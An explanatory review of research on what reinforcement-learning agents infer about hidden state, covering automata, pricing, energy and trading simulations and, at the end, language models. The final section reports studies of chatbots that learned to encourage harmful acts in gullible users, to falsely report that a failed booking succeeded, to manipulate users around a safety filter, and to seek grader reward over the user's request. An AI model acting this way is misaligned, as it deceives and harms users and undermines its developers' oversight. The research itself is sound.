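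PPO, a stronger policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, did better on parity. Success rose to about 0.80 and the probe's advantage to between 13 and 20 points, out of a possible 46 or so. Results varied widely between training runs.

Allchin then made the counting harder by changing the divisor. The last column below compares the probe's advantage with its advantage on a network also trained directly to predict the state.

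| Divisor | Success with PPO | Share of the state information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Divisibility by 2 is easy because it depends only on the last digit. With a divisor of 11, the network that also learned to predict the state had a success rate 0.43 higher than the agent trained on reward alone. That agent could therefore have succeeded much more often by learning the state, but it mostly failed to learn it.

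### Why early actions get so little credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a later reward. When the only reward comes at the end, every decision in the episode receives the same signal (*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, 2026). The parity task adds a second difficulty because a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so actions taken before it have no effect on the average reward.

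Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the obstacle to learning by how much information an action carries about the return, given the state, when training begins. They argue that rare rewards are not the real obstacle, because adding a constant to every reward would make rewards frequent without making the task easier. For a parity agent that starts out choosing at random, the last action carries 1 bit and every earlier action carries none, which averages 0.03 bits per step over an episode of 32 symbols.

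At first, the agent learns little even from its last action. Choosing 0 at the end wins if the count so far is even and loses if it is odd. If the agent doesn't know the count, 0 and 1 do equally well on average, just as buying and selling at 50 do for a battery agent without memory.

The battery agent can escape because even a rough memory of the first price raises its reward. A network learning parity gets no such benefit from a rough count. Suppose its memory holds the parity of all the symbols except one, chosen at random. The missing symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the memory gives no evidence about the true parity, and using it doesn't raise the reward.

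Allchin derives a limit on the training signal that reaches an early action. If s steps follow the action, the signal is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c) × σ)ˢ

where σ measures how much of the difference between states can survive one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c at 0.5 and ten steps to go, the factor is about 0.001. For divisibility by 5, σ is 0.81 and the factor is 0.37. The derivation assumes that the agent's later choices don't respond to the symbols in between, which is roughly true of an untrained agent. A trained agent could get around the limit, for example by remembering a random symbol and repeating it later, which cancels its effect on parity. Allchin therefore presents this as a candidate explanation, and not as a proof that learning is impossible.

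Work on parity problems in language models also suggests that training fails because feedback is missing. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of parity calculations on which supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning fails, because the model is exponentially unlikely to produce a complete correct answer by chance. Revealing part of the answer lets the model learn the rest. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps of a parity calculation in a single update when each step has its own reward.

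Hidden state also makes it harder to judge a decision by its result. An agent that fails may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen sensibly but lacked a fact it needed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, finds that most current methods don't distinguish these cases.

### Machines that never forget

Parity belongs to a class called permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A 1 swaps even and odd, and a 0 leaves them as they are, so changing any one symbol in the sequence changes the final state. A machine that records only whether the latest symbol was a 0 also has two states, but each new symbol wipes out the effect of all the earlier ones, so an agent needs to remember only the latest symbol.

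Anyone with the automaton's table can check for this property before training. To test whether it predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each with PPO. He counted training on an automaton as a failure if the probe's average recovery was below 0.5, on a scale where constant guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Training failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%) and 20 of the 50 others (40%).

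The result doesn't depend much on the details of the test. With a more flexible probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. When Allchin varied the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, the failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%.

Still, the property only suggests that training may fail. PPO learned divisibility by 3 well, even though it is a permutation automaton. Allchin found no structural feature that explained the 20 failures among the other automata. Small changes to a task can also help a lot. For divisibility by 5, adding a symbol that leaves the state unchanged raised success from 0.50 to 0.89, because an agent could then reach a winning state and try to stay there.

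### Low reward with and without the state

Most of the agents that hadn't learned the state were also bad at the task, and few had found a shortcut that earned high reward without it. Of the 106 failures, only 2 had a success rate of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. This fits the theorems, which apply only to near-optimal agents.

The opposite was more common. On 21 of the 153 automata, the probe could read the state but the agent's success rate was below 0.85. In one of Allchin's hand-made tasks, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1000. The probe beat constant guessing by 62 points, but the agent's success rate was 0.41. Such an agent can't be distinguished by reward alone from one that never learned the state, although the two may need different remedies. The intervention tests on a similar task also showed that some agents with a readable state use it and others hardly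 do.

Allchin saw the same separation in a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which he trained on divisibility by 7 with episodes of eight symbols. Even before training, a probe identified the state with 87% accuracy, compared with about 14% by chance. Success rose to roughly the best possible in five of six training runs, but in four of those it then collapsed to 0.13, below the 0.18 of random play. Probes could still read the state in both collapsed models he tested.

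### Memory that an agent has but doesn't use

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. An unseen force pushes an object around, and the agent sees only the object's position. The agent is penalised for the object's distance from zero and for the effort of pushing it back. The best possible controller has an average penalty of 0.199. The best controller without memory does almost as well, at 0.220, so a good policy exists even for an agent that ignores the past.

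A standard learner misses the unseen force. It trains a policy together with a critic, which predicts future costs from the current position. The force keeps replacing whatever displacement the agent removes, so displacement seems to persist. Because the critic cannot represent the force, it treats this persistence as an effect of the position itself. It then greatly overestimates how much worse a large displacement is than a small one, and the policy learns to push back much too hard. When the critic uses one-step lookahead, the average updates converge to a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best policy without memory.

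Giving the agent a history did not solve the problem. Gözel trained neural networks with PPO and gave some of them the last 32 observations, which contain enough information to estimate the force. What mattered was how many steps of actual costs the learner added up before relying on the critic's prediction:

| Typical lookahead | Cost without history | Cost with 32 observations |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 0.318 | 0.317 |
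| About 80 steps | 0.234 | 0.227 |

No agent did better than 0.220 in any run, so no agent with a history gained what it could have from estimating the force. The force typically persists for about 20 steps, and in the exact solution most of the excess cost disappears only once the lookahead is two to three times that long.

This evidence comes from one kind of environment and one training method, and Gözel did not test recurrent networks. An earlier implementation, with a shorter training run, did show a benefit from the history. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that memory can also corrupt the policy, because networks with memory wrongly assign value to irrelevant parts of the history.

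### Real records and larger tasks

In small artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible reward and know the true hidden state at every step, so they can prove that a particular failure happens. They can't tell from these tasks how often it happens elsewhere. For example, Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata in his test, but the kind he expected to be hardest, in which the agent also has little control, makes up only about 1% of random automata that pass his selection rules.

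He therefore also reconstructed automata from real rules and records. The checksum on retail barcodes gave a permutation automaton with 20 states. The agent trained on it fell 82% short of the best possible reward, and the probe performed close to chance. Seven records of real processes, including loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines, gave automata that were not permutation automata, and agents learned all seven. These seven reconstructions greatly simplify the processes, and five of them have only two states.

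*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with memory, trained by three different methods, on larger tasks such as mazes, the game Battleship and controlling simulated robots from images. They did better than agents that saw only the current observation, but worse than agents given more information about the state. This suggests that agents trained on reward often recover part of what is hidden.

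A better score doesn't always mean that an agent has inferred the hidden variable. Tao and colleagues found that in some robot tasks, recurrent networks with some inputs missing did better than memoryless networks with all the inputs. Success also doesn't prove that reward shaped the agent's memory. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), agents solved several tasks with recurrent layers that kept their random starting weights, because the trained layers around them learned to use whatever the recurrent layers stored.

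### Two hotels

Two studies of hotel pricing come closer to the battery agent's situation. In *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated two hotels that each have 100 rooms to sell over 30 days, at one of seven prices from 100 to 220. An agent sets Hotel A's prices, and its reward is that hotel's revenue. Hotel B follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms run out, as the date of the stay approaches and as the market strengthens. Guests book one of the hotels or neither, depending partly on the prices.

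The agent sees its own unsold rooms and bookings, the state of the market and, in some versions, Hotel B's last three prices. It can't see how many rooms Hotel B has left. That number affects Hotel B's next price, and so how many guests will choose Hotel A.

In the first study, a Q-learning agent initially charged the lowest price every day. It sold 98% of its rooms and earned 98.3 per available room (total revenue divided by 100). With more exploration it earned about 104, not far below the 108 that Hotel B earned in the study's final comparison. Someone who looked only at revenue could easily have missed that the agent sold about 95% of its rooms at an average price of about 109, while Hotel B sold 77% at an average of 141.

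Zhu and Chang trained stronger agents with PPO for their second study in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026). The last column below is the sum of the differences in how often the hotels used each price, from 0 for identical use to 2 for no overlap.

| Hotel A's agent | Revenue per room, A | Revenue per room, B | Average price, A | Average price, B | Difference in prices used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
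| PPO | 93.6 | 106.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 0.46 |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 95.0 | 101.2 | 122.3 | 131.8 | 0.54 |
| PPO, critic sees hidden information in training | 94.5 | 110.2 | 128.3 | 137.7 | 0.66 |
| PPO with the remedy described below | 108.1 | 107.9 | 140.3 | 140.6 | 0.02 |

The first three agents earned clearly less than their rival, so anyone looking only at revenue would have noticed the problem. They also did poorly at maximizing their own reward. A policy that copied Hotel B's pricing earned 107.9, about 15% more than the plain PPO agent. Neither adding memory nor giving the critic hidden information about Hotel B during training made much difference.

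An agent that prices differently from Hotel B may still have inferred the number of Hotel B's unsold rooms. The reward doesn't depend on Hotel A resembling its rival, and an agent that knew the hidden number might have good reasons to price differently. Zhu and Chang did not probe the networks, so the studies show only the agents' behavior, not what they represented.

The researchers tested how much the hidden number, Hotel B's count of unsold rooms, matters for predicting Hotel B's price. They trained one network to predict the current price from what Hotel A can see, and another that also received the hidden number. The first network was 76.9% accurate and the second 95.5%, so the missing number accounts for most of the first network's errors. No pricing agent received the number as an input, so it remains unknown whether an agent that had it would have earned more.

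The remedy uses the first of these predictions. The agent learns how likely Hotel B is to charge each price, given what Hotel A can see, and then trains on

reward = revenue per available room − β × KL(agent's price probabilities, predicted price probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 30, Hotel A closely matched Hotel B in revenue, average price and how often it charged each price. In the first study, Hotel A earned 3.7 less per room than Hotel B when the penalty was removed.

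Most of the improvement came from imitating Hotel B. The imitation policy that earned 107.9 drew its prices at random from the predicted probabilities and was never trained on revenue. Reward helped more when Hotel A had 120 rooms and exact imitation no longer suited it. In that case, the agent trained with the remedy earned 92.0 per room, compared with 91.3 for pure imitation, mainly by filling more rooms.

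Zhu and Chang found a similar gap between results and behaviour in a simulated advertising auction. An expert that can see its remaining budget earns an average value of 0.482 per step. An imitator that can't see the budget, and always makes the bid it predicts the expert is most likely to make, earns 0.475. But it makes 60% of its bids at the expert's most common bid level, compared with 43% for the expert. A second imitator, which samples its bids from the predicted probabilities, earns slightly less (0.467) but matches the expert's 43%. Both imitators learned from the expert's bids and not from reward, so the experiment shows that agents can get similar results while behaving differently, but not what they would have learned from reward.

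## What agents in simulated markets infer from prices

The hotel experiments did not show whether the agents had inferred how many rooms their rival still had. Most research on agents in simulated markets has a similar gap, because researchers usually report how much the agents earned and a total for the whole market, such as peak demand, and neither shows what an agent inferred. A few experiments reveal more because the researchers hid the price from some agents, gave them different kinds of information, or forced a seller to change its price.

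### Households that see only the last price

*Demand-Side Scheduling Based on Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Smart Grids* (Lee, Wang and Niyato, 2020) simulates households whose agents decide when to run appliances such as washing machines and water heaters. Each half hour, an agent can delay any waiting task. It observes its own five appliances, their waiting tasks and the last price of electricity. It can't observe the other households, and its network has no memory, so the last price is its only direct evidence about them.

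Apart from a constant factor, the price is

price = highest total consumption in a recent half hour ÷ average total consumption per half hour

and each household's agent receives

reward = −(price × household's energy use) + w × household's energy use

The second term, with weight w, keeps an agent from saving money by never running anything.

In a grid of eight households, Lee and colleagues trained some agents without the time of day, some without the last price and some with both. Agents without the time did about as well as agents with both. Agents without the price had a "marked decrease" in reward and higher electricity costs. The researchers plot these differences but give no numbers. Their explanation is that the price indirectly reveals the other households' strategies.

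The experiment shows that the price is useful to the agents, but they could benefit from it without estimating anything about their neighbours. The last price is a good forecast of the next one, because both cover nearly the same half hours. Suppose the price covers four half hours in which the households used 10, 10, 10 and 30 units. The peak is 30 and the average is 15, so the price is 2. If they use 10 units in the next half hour, the four most recent figures are 10, 10, 30 and 10, and the price is still 2. An agent that delays tasks whenever the last price was high will therefore save money.

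This price is also a poor indicator of the level of demand. Consumption of 100, 100, 100 and 300 units also gives a price of 2. If the households use 20 units instead of 10 in the fifth half hour, the price falls to 1.71, because the average rises while the peak stays the same. At best, an agent could infer from the price how uneven recent consumption has been.

During training for the price test, the households' agents shared a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The critic received information about every household's appliances, although each agent chose its actions from its own observations. Agents with separate critics did almost as well in a grid of 32 households, but the price test didn't use them, so it doesn't isolate what an agent can learn from its own reward and the price.

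The clearest effect was on total demand. The trained agents spread the morning peak across the afternoon, which lowered the price for everyone, but they flattened the evening peak less. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because each batch of training experience ended at midnight, so agents had little chance to learn that moving evening tasks into the night would increase their reward. The reward has no separate term for total demand, but total demand determines the price, so training still rewarded the households for flattening it together.

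Lee and colleagues also compared their agents with a scheduler that plans a whole day in advance from average needs. The agents earned over 10% more reward. In that comparison, each household's price depended only on the hour and its own consumption, so the result isn't evidence that the agents inferred anything about neighbouring households.

### Neighbours who trade electricity

In *Decentralized Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources through Local Energy Markets*, May, Taylor and Musilek (2024) trained agents that are more like the battery agent. Their simulation used a year of hourly data from 17 buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each agent controlled one building's battery, and its network had a recurrent memory. Its reward was how much it lowered the building's bill compared with a simple rule that used the battery to make the building as self-sufficient as possible.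 The reward did not refer to the community's total demand.

Compared with leaving the batteries idle, the agents cut the community's average daily electricity imports by 21.93%, exports by 84.46% and peak by 27.02%.

The market's pricing made cuts like these likely. If the grid sells electricity at 20 cents a unit and buys it at 8, a building that stores a spare unit of solar power at noon gives up 8 cents but avoids paying 20 in the evening. When the community as a whole has a surplus at noon and a shortage in the evening, storing that unit reduces both its exports and its imports by one unit.

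The local market extends this incentive to the neighbours. Its price depends on the ratio of supply to demand, and trading there is always better than trading with the grid. When solar power is plentiful, a building with room in its battery can buy a neighbour's surplus cheaply and sell it back when power is scarce. Lower bills therefore tend to accompany smaller swings in community demand, even if no agent knows anything about the community.

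May and colleagues include a comparison showing that little knowledge of the community was necessary. In the middle column below, each building smooths only its own load, using a perfect forecast.

| | Batteries idle | Each building smooths its own load | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily import (kWh) | 258.54 | 214.81 | 201.83 |
| Average daily export (kWh) | 77.48 | 26.49 | 12.04 |
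| Average daily peak (kW) | 25.61 | 19.95 | 18.69 |
| Average daily total of hourly changes (kW) | 4.28 | 2.87 | 3.15 |

Buildings that ignored their neighbours cut imports 77% as much as the agents did, exports 78% as much and the daily peak 82% as much. They reduced hour-to-hour changes more than the agents did. The agents' remaining advantage could come from responding to the market or from storing energy for several days. The researchers think the agents did store energy for that long.

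Community demand wasn't well hidden in this experiment either. Each agent received the last price and also the total quantities that buyers and sellers had offered in the last round of trading, so it could respond to conditions in the community without inferring anything. May and colleagues say that preliminary tests suggested all of the inputs were necessary for good decisions, which is some evidence that the agents used them. They did not probe or edit the networks' memory.

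They also report that bills and community totals improved together during training. Savings had a correlation of −0.99 with average daily import but only −0.47 with the highest peak of the year, so the agents influenced typical days more consistently than the worst hour. These correlations describe an aggregate effect and would be the same whether or not the agents represented community demand.

### Traders who have to estimate a hidden level

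The trading experiments by Macrì and colleagues come closer to testing inference. In their simplest market, the price drifts towards a hidden level that can be 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. They trained five agents with the same trading method. Every agent saw the current price and its own holdings, and the agents differed only in what other information they received.

| Additional information | Average reward |
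|---|---|
| The true hidden level | 110.17 |
| Estimated probability of each level | 25.65 |
| A memory trained together with the trading policy | 15.70 |
| None | 8.82 |
| A forecast of the next price | 8.69 |

Only the agent with a memory shows what reward can teach, because training on trading profits shaped what it remembered. It earned 78% more than the agent that saw only the current price, so it must have used earlier prices. Macrì and colleagues did not probe its memory, so they can't say whether it contained an estimate of the hidden level. Some of its trades look odd, such as selling when the price is already low. Such a sale makes sense if the memory indicates that the hidden level has fallen, but it could also be a mistake.

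The agent that received estimated probabilities for each level earned more, but it did not learn from reward how to estimate them. A separate network learned that from simulated prices labelled with the true level, and a trader in a real market would not have those labels. The trading agent learned from reward how to use the estimates. With the same price and holdings, it made different trades depending on which level was more probable.

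A forecast of the next price added nothing, even though the forecasting network saw 50 earlier prices and the network that estimated probabilities saw only 10. This is probably because one step reveals very little about the hidden level. Suppose the price moves a twentieth of the way to that level at each step. From a price of 1.00, the expected next price is 1.005 if the level is 1.1 and 1.000 if the level is 1.0, so a forecast that is wrong by only 0.005 can confuse the two levels. Macrì and colleagues also point out that a single forecast leaves out how uncertain the trader should be.

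Knowing the true level helped far more than any estimate did. Poor estimation probably explains only a small part of this gap, because the network's probabilities were close to the correct belief state, with an average total variation distance of 0.09. Most of the gap probably reflects information that past prices don't contain, but none of the five agents received the exact belief state, so the experiment doesn't settle this. Giving the network more history did not always improve its estimates. With the same amount of training, the distance was 0.07 with 20 earlier prices and 0.12 with 100.

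All the learning agents did worse in markets with more hidden variables. When the speed of the drift and the size of the random movements also changed without warning, average reward fell to 4.52 for agents using estimated probabilities, 1.28 for those using a learned memory and −0.08 for those using a forecast.

The researchers then tried two of the methods on real prices of Intel shares and a fund of semiconductor companies. They trained on about a week of data and tested on one day, 5 September 2025. The agent with estimated probabilities made a profit of 1.296 in the study's normalised units, and the agent with a learned memory lost 0.643. The profitable agent's average gain per step was only slightly larger than its standard error (1.067 against 0.925 hundredths of a percent), so its profit may have been due to luck. The hidden levels were estimates from a statistical model, because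 nobody knows the true hidden level of a real market, or whether there is one.

### Information in a manipulator's memory

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) measured what a trader's memory contained. Their market has one large trader and 20,000 small ones, most of whom tend to buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. The large trader is a small recurrent network with eight memory values. Its reward is the return on its portfolio after 2,000 days. They trained the network with an evolution strategy rather than a policy-gradient method, trying 40 versions at a time and moving towards those that earned more.

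The researchers estimated the mutual information between the memory and the next day's return. They recorded the memory's eight values every day and reduced them to one number, their position along the direction in which they varied most. They sorted this number into ten bins and the next day's return into four, then counted how often each combination occurred. Across five markets that differed in how strongly the small traders followed the price, the estimates ranged from 0.019 to 0.107 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four return bins.

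Some of this information is probably an artefact of the method. With 2,000 days and 40 combinations of bins, the estimate would be about 0.01 bits by chance even if the memory and the returns were unrelated. That is about half of the lowest estimate but only a tenth of the highest, so in some of the markets the memory probably did carry a little information about the next return.

That information needn't be an inference about other traders. The large trader's own orders move the price, so a memory that encodes a plan to keep buying will predict a price rise. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the memory with the raw inputs, which include the price change over the last five days and the price's distance from its long-run value, so the network may just have been passing these inputs along.

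The trader also didn't need a memory, since a smaller network without one earned an average return of 50%, compared with 37.7% for the recurrent network. Across the five markets, more information didn't go with higher returns. The trader with 0.019 bits earned 40.8%, while the one with 0.092 bits earned 35.7%. Zhou and colleagues used the information to calculate an upper limit on profits, and profits stayed well below it in every market. They describe this as a consistency check, not a sharp test.

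The study gives much stronger evidence that the agent steers the price. The agent repeats a cycle that nobody programmed. It buys for about 26 days, then buys and sells at the same time for about 38 days, which pushes the price up. It then sells for about 130 days and waits for about 28. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycle was almost as large when the researchers removed the small traders' demand, so it doesn't depend on predicting what those traders will do.

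### Sellers who remember each other's prices

When several learning agents sell the same product, none of them knows the state of demand or what its rivals will do next. Economists worry that such agents will learn to collude, which here means keeping prices high by punishing any seller that undercuts the others. No seller's reward includes its rivals' profits or the customers' costs.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulates two sellers of identical goods. The cheaper seller gets every customer, and the two split the market if their prices are equal. In each round, demand is high or low with equal probability, regardless of earlier rounds. Both sellers see current demand and both prices from the previous round. They learn by Q-learning with a table instead of a neural network, so it is easy to see exactly what information they have. Competition would drive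 the price to about zero, and a monopolist would charge 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high.

With a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome, seen in 49% of the runs, was that both sellers always charged the same price, whether demand was high or low. That price averaged 2.66 and earned the sellers 81% of the profit they would have made by splitting a monopoly. These sellers saw demand in every round, but it didn't affect their prices as long as nobody undercut. When the discount factor was roughly between 0.70 and 0.85, the most common pattern was to charge less when demand was high, which makes undercutting less tempting when it would win the most customers.

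To find out what kept prices high, Ye forced one seller to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount and then let both continue as they had learned. Prices dropped quickly, stayed low for a while and then jumped back. A seller that undercut when demand was low ended up with, on average, 81% of the profit it would otherwise have made, compared with 91% when demand was high.

This is good evidence that the sellers use past prices. Their only inputs are current demand and the previous prices, and undercutting doesn't change demand, so the rival's reaction must depend on the previous prices. But a past price is an observation, not a hidden variable. The test doesn't show that either seller estimates the other's strategy, since a table that lists a low price after every undercut is enough to produce the punishment.

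High prices don't always require a memory of past prices. Ye cites a 2024 result by Dolgopolov that learning algorithms can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without taking past play into account, provided that they learn quickly. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. High prices alone therefore don't show that sellers remember and punish.

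Hidden demand makes it harder to detect a rival's deviation. If a seller can see only the market price, an unexpectedly low price could mean weak demand or a rival selling more. In a 2021 study that Ye describes, Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under these conditions, and the agents still colluded. They learned strategies like those economists had derived in 1984, in which an unexpectedly low price sets off a temporary price war. A seller can follow such a rule without estimating demand, although it will sometimes start a price war when its rival has not deviated.

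Collusion was fragile when only one of Ye's two sellers could observe demand. The informed seller lowered its price when demand was high, and the uninformed seller responded as if it had been undercut. The price wars that followed left prices low at both levels of demand. The uninformed seller might have avoided this by inferring demand from its own sales, but its inputs didn't include sales.

Even when both sellers saw demand, the punishments did not always make undercutting unprofitable. In 17% of the runs when demand was low, and 31% when it was high, a seller could have earned more by undercutting but had not learned to. The sellers also needed about 2.3 million rounds on average to settle on their strategies. At one price change a minute, that would take more than four years, and the market and both algorithms would have to stay the same throughout.

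### Hiding demand from the sellers

Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, tested whether a rule against sharing market data would curb collusion. They used a similar market, where an intermediary sees demand and decides what to tell the sellers.

In theory, hiding demand helps sellers collude because neither can wait for a round of high demand to undercut the other. But it also forces them to charge 4 in every round, when they could earn more by charging 3 if demand is low and 5 if it is high. With demand hidden, their best joint profit is 16 per round as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5. With demand visible, it is 9 at a discount factor of 0.5, because they have to cut their prices sharply in rounds of high demand to remove the temptation to undercut. The profit with visible demand passes 16 at a discount factor of about 0.59 and reaches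 17 at a slightly higher one. Hiding demand should therefore raise the profits of impatient sellers and slightly lower those of patient ones.

The Q-learning agents did the opposite, with patient sellers earning more when demand was hidden and impatient sellers earning more when they could see it. Wang and Ye found the same reversal with a different model of demand, in which customers don't all switch to the cheaper seller. They conclude that restricting information could strengthen collusion between patient algorithms.

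The patient sellers did better with demand hidden, but they could not have inferred current demand from past prices, because demand in each round is independent of earlier rounds. Part of the explanation may be that they had fewer situations to learn about. A seller's table covers 121 combinations of previous prices when demand is hidden, and 484 combinations of previous prices, current demand and previous demand when it is visible. A larger table takes longer to learn, but that wouldn't explain why impatient sellers did better with demand visible.

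In one version with partial information, the intermediary always reported high demand correctly but sometimes reported low demand as high. At the best misreporting rate, the sellers earned even more than they did with full information at every discount factor. Their profits therefore depended on what they were told about demand, which is evidence that they used the reports.

*Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) simulates wireless companies that share radio frequencies, so a company's customers get worse service when its rivals attract more users. The agents running these companies aren't told how demand depends on price and congestion. They see only what every company did in the last few rounds, and each receives its own revenue as its reward. The battery agent must work out something about demand from recent prices, but these agents don't have to, because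 the relationship stays the same throughout training and the network can build good prices into its weights. Zai and Berry found that congestion could make collusion stronger or weaker, depending on the learning algorithm and on whether the companies chose prices or quantities.

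## Language models that infer facts about users and graders

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the conversation so far is its history, the reply is its action, and the reward is a score for the reply. The score may come from a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, or from an automatic grader, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests or a second model that rates the reply.

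A language model's score often depends on facts that the conversation doesn't state. For example, a user may want frank advice or may give a thumbs up only for encouragement. A grader may check only whether code passes its tests, or may also penalise untidy code. Such facts are hidden variables if the text contains evidence about them, and a model can then score higher by replying differently to different users or graders. Training strengthens the model's use of hints in a conversation in the same way that it strengthens the battery agent's use of a remembered price.

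### What pretraining has already supplied

The battery agent starts with random weights, so it has to learn to remember prices entirely from reward. A language model has already been pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A network can predict the next line of a letter more easily if it represents the writer as lonely or easily swayed, so pretraining gives a model many representations of people. The text also includes exam rubrics, software tests and papers about how developers train and test AI systems. Allchin's small language model had a similar head start.

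Reward may then only need to connect an existing representation to behaviour. This is easiest if the model already behaves in the rewarded way sometimes, because training can only strengthen replies that the model produces. A model that encourages a gullible user's bad idea in one reply out of a thousand has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand replies, compared with 0.1% for a model that does so in one reply out of a million.

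Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained language models on instruction-following tasks that also secretly rewarded certain keywords. The visible and hidden rewards competed, and a model's behaviour before training often predicted whether it would start to exploit the hidden one.

### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model replied to users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Further training then made approved kinds of reply more likely and rejected kinds less likely.

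In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing. "Gameable" users approved if the chatbot encouraged them, and the others did not. The model saw a short background on each user but was not told how that user would rate its reply. The background implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

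Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding appropriately to the vast majority. It also gave different advice to two users whose backgrounds were almost identical except for the character traits that made one of them gameable.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can learn to treat gameable users differently even when they make up only 2% of users. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. A model that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which wins approval 79% of the time. If the model can tell the users apart and encourages only the gameable ones, its overall approval rate rises slightly, to 80.2%. But its approval rate among gameable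 users rises from 30% to 90%, and feedback from other users doesn't cancel out this gain as long as the model can distinguish the two groups.

With these numbers, encouragement is better only if the probability that the user is gameable is above 0.54. When just 2% of users are gameable, the model needs evidence about 57 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from anyone else. The backgrounds in the experiment probably made this easy, because the researchers had asked for backgrounds that implied gullibility or independence. Still, Williams and colleagues found the same targeting when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could also learn from other differences that predicted feedback.

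The model clearly uses information about the user, but it may not have a general representation of vulnerability. A learned link between certain phrases and a certain kind of reply would produce the same behaviour. The researchers did not probe the model's internal activity, but they let a version trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice to gameable users as good for them, even though its training had not included written reasoning. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

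Paid raters are harder to target individually because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people who checked their answers.

### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

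They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

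In another setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned it. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter changed which replies could earn reward, and training reinforced a kind of manipulation that the filter was worse at detecting.

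Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. Even when every user was gameable, training often had no effect on the model's scores for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In the therapy setting where 2% of users were gameable, training did not change the scores. Adding safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on these tests without removing the harmful behaviour. A test can therefore miss the behaviour unless it includes the kinds of user that the model has learned to single out.

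The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments show that training can teach a model to target users when a few of them reward bad advice, but they don't show how many real users do so.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

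Later work has looked at graders as well as users. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves just like a model that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. (A belief here is a claim the model acts on as if it were true, not a full set of probabilities.)

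*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's post about the study, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

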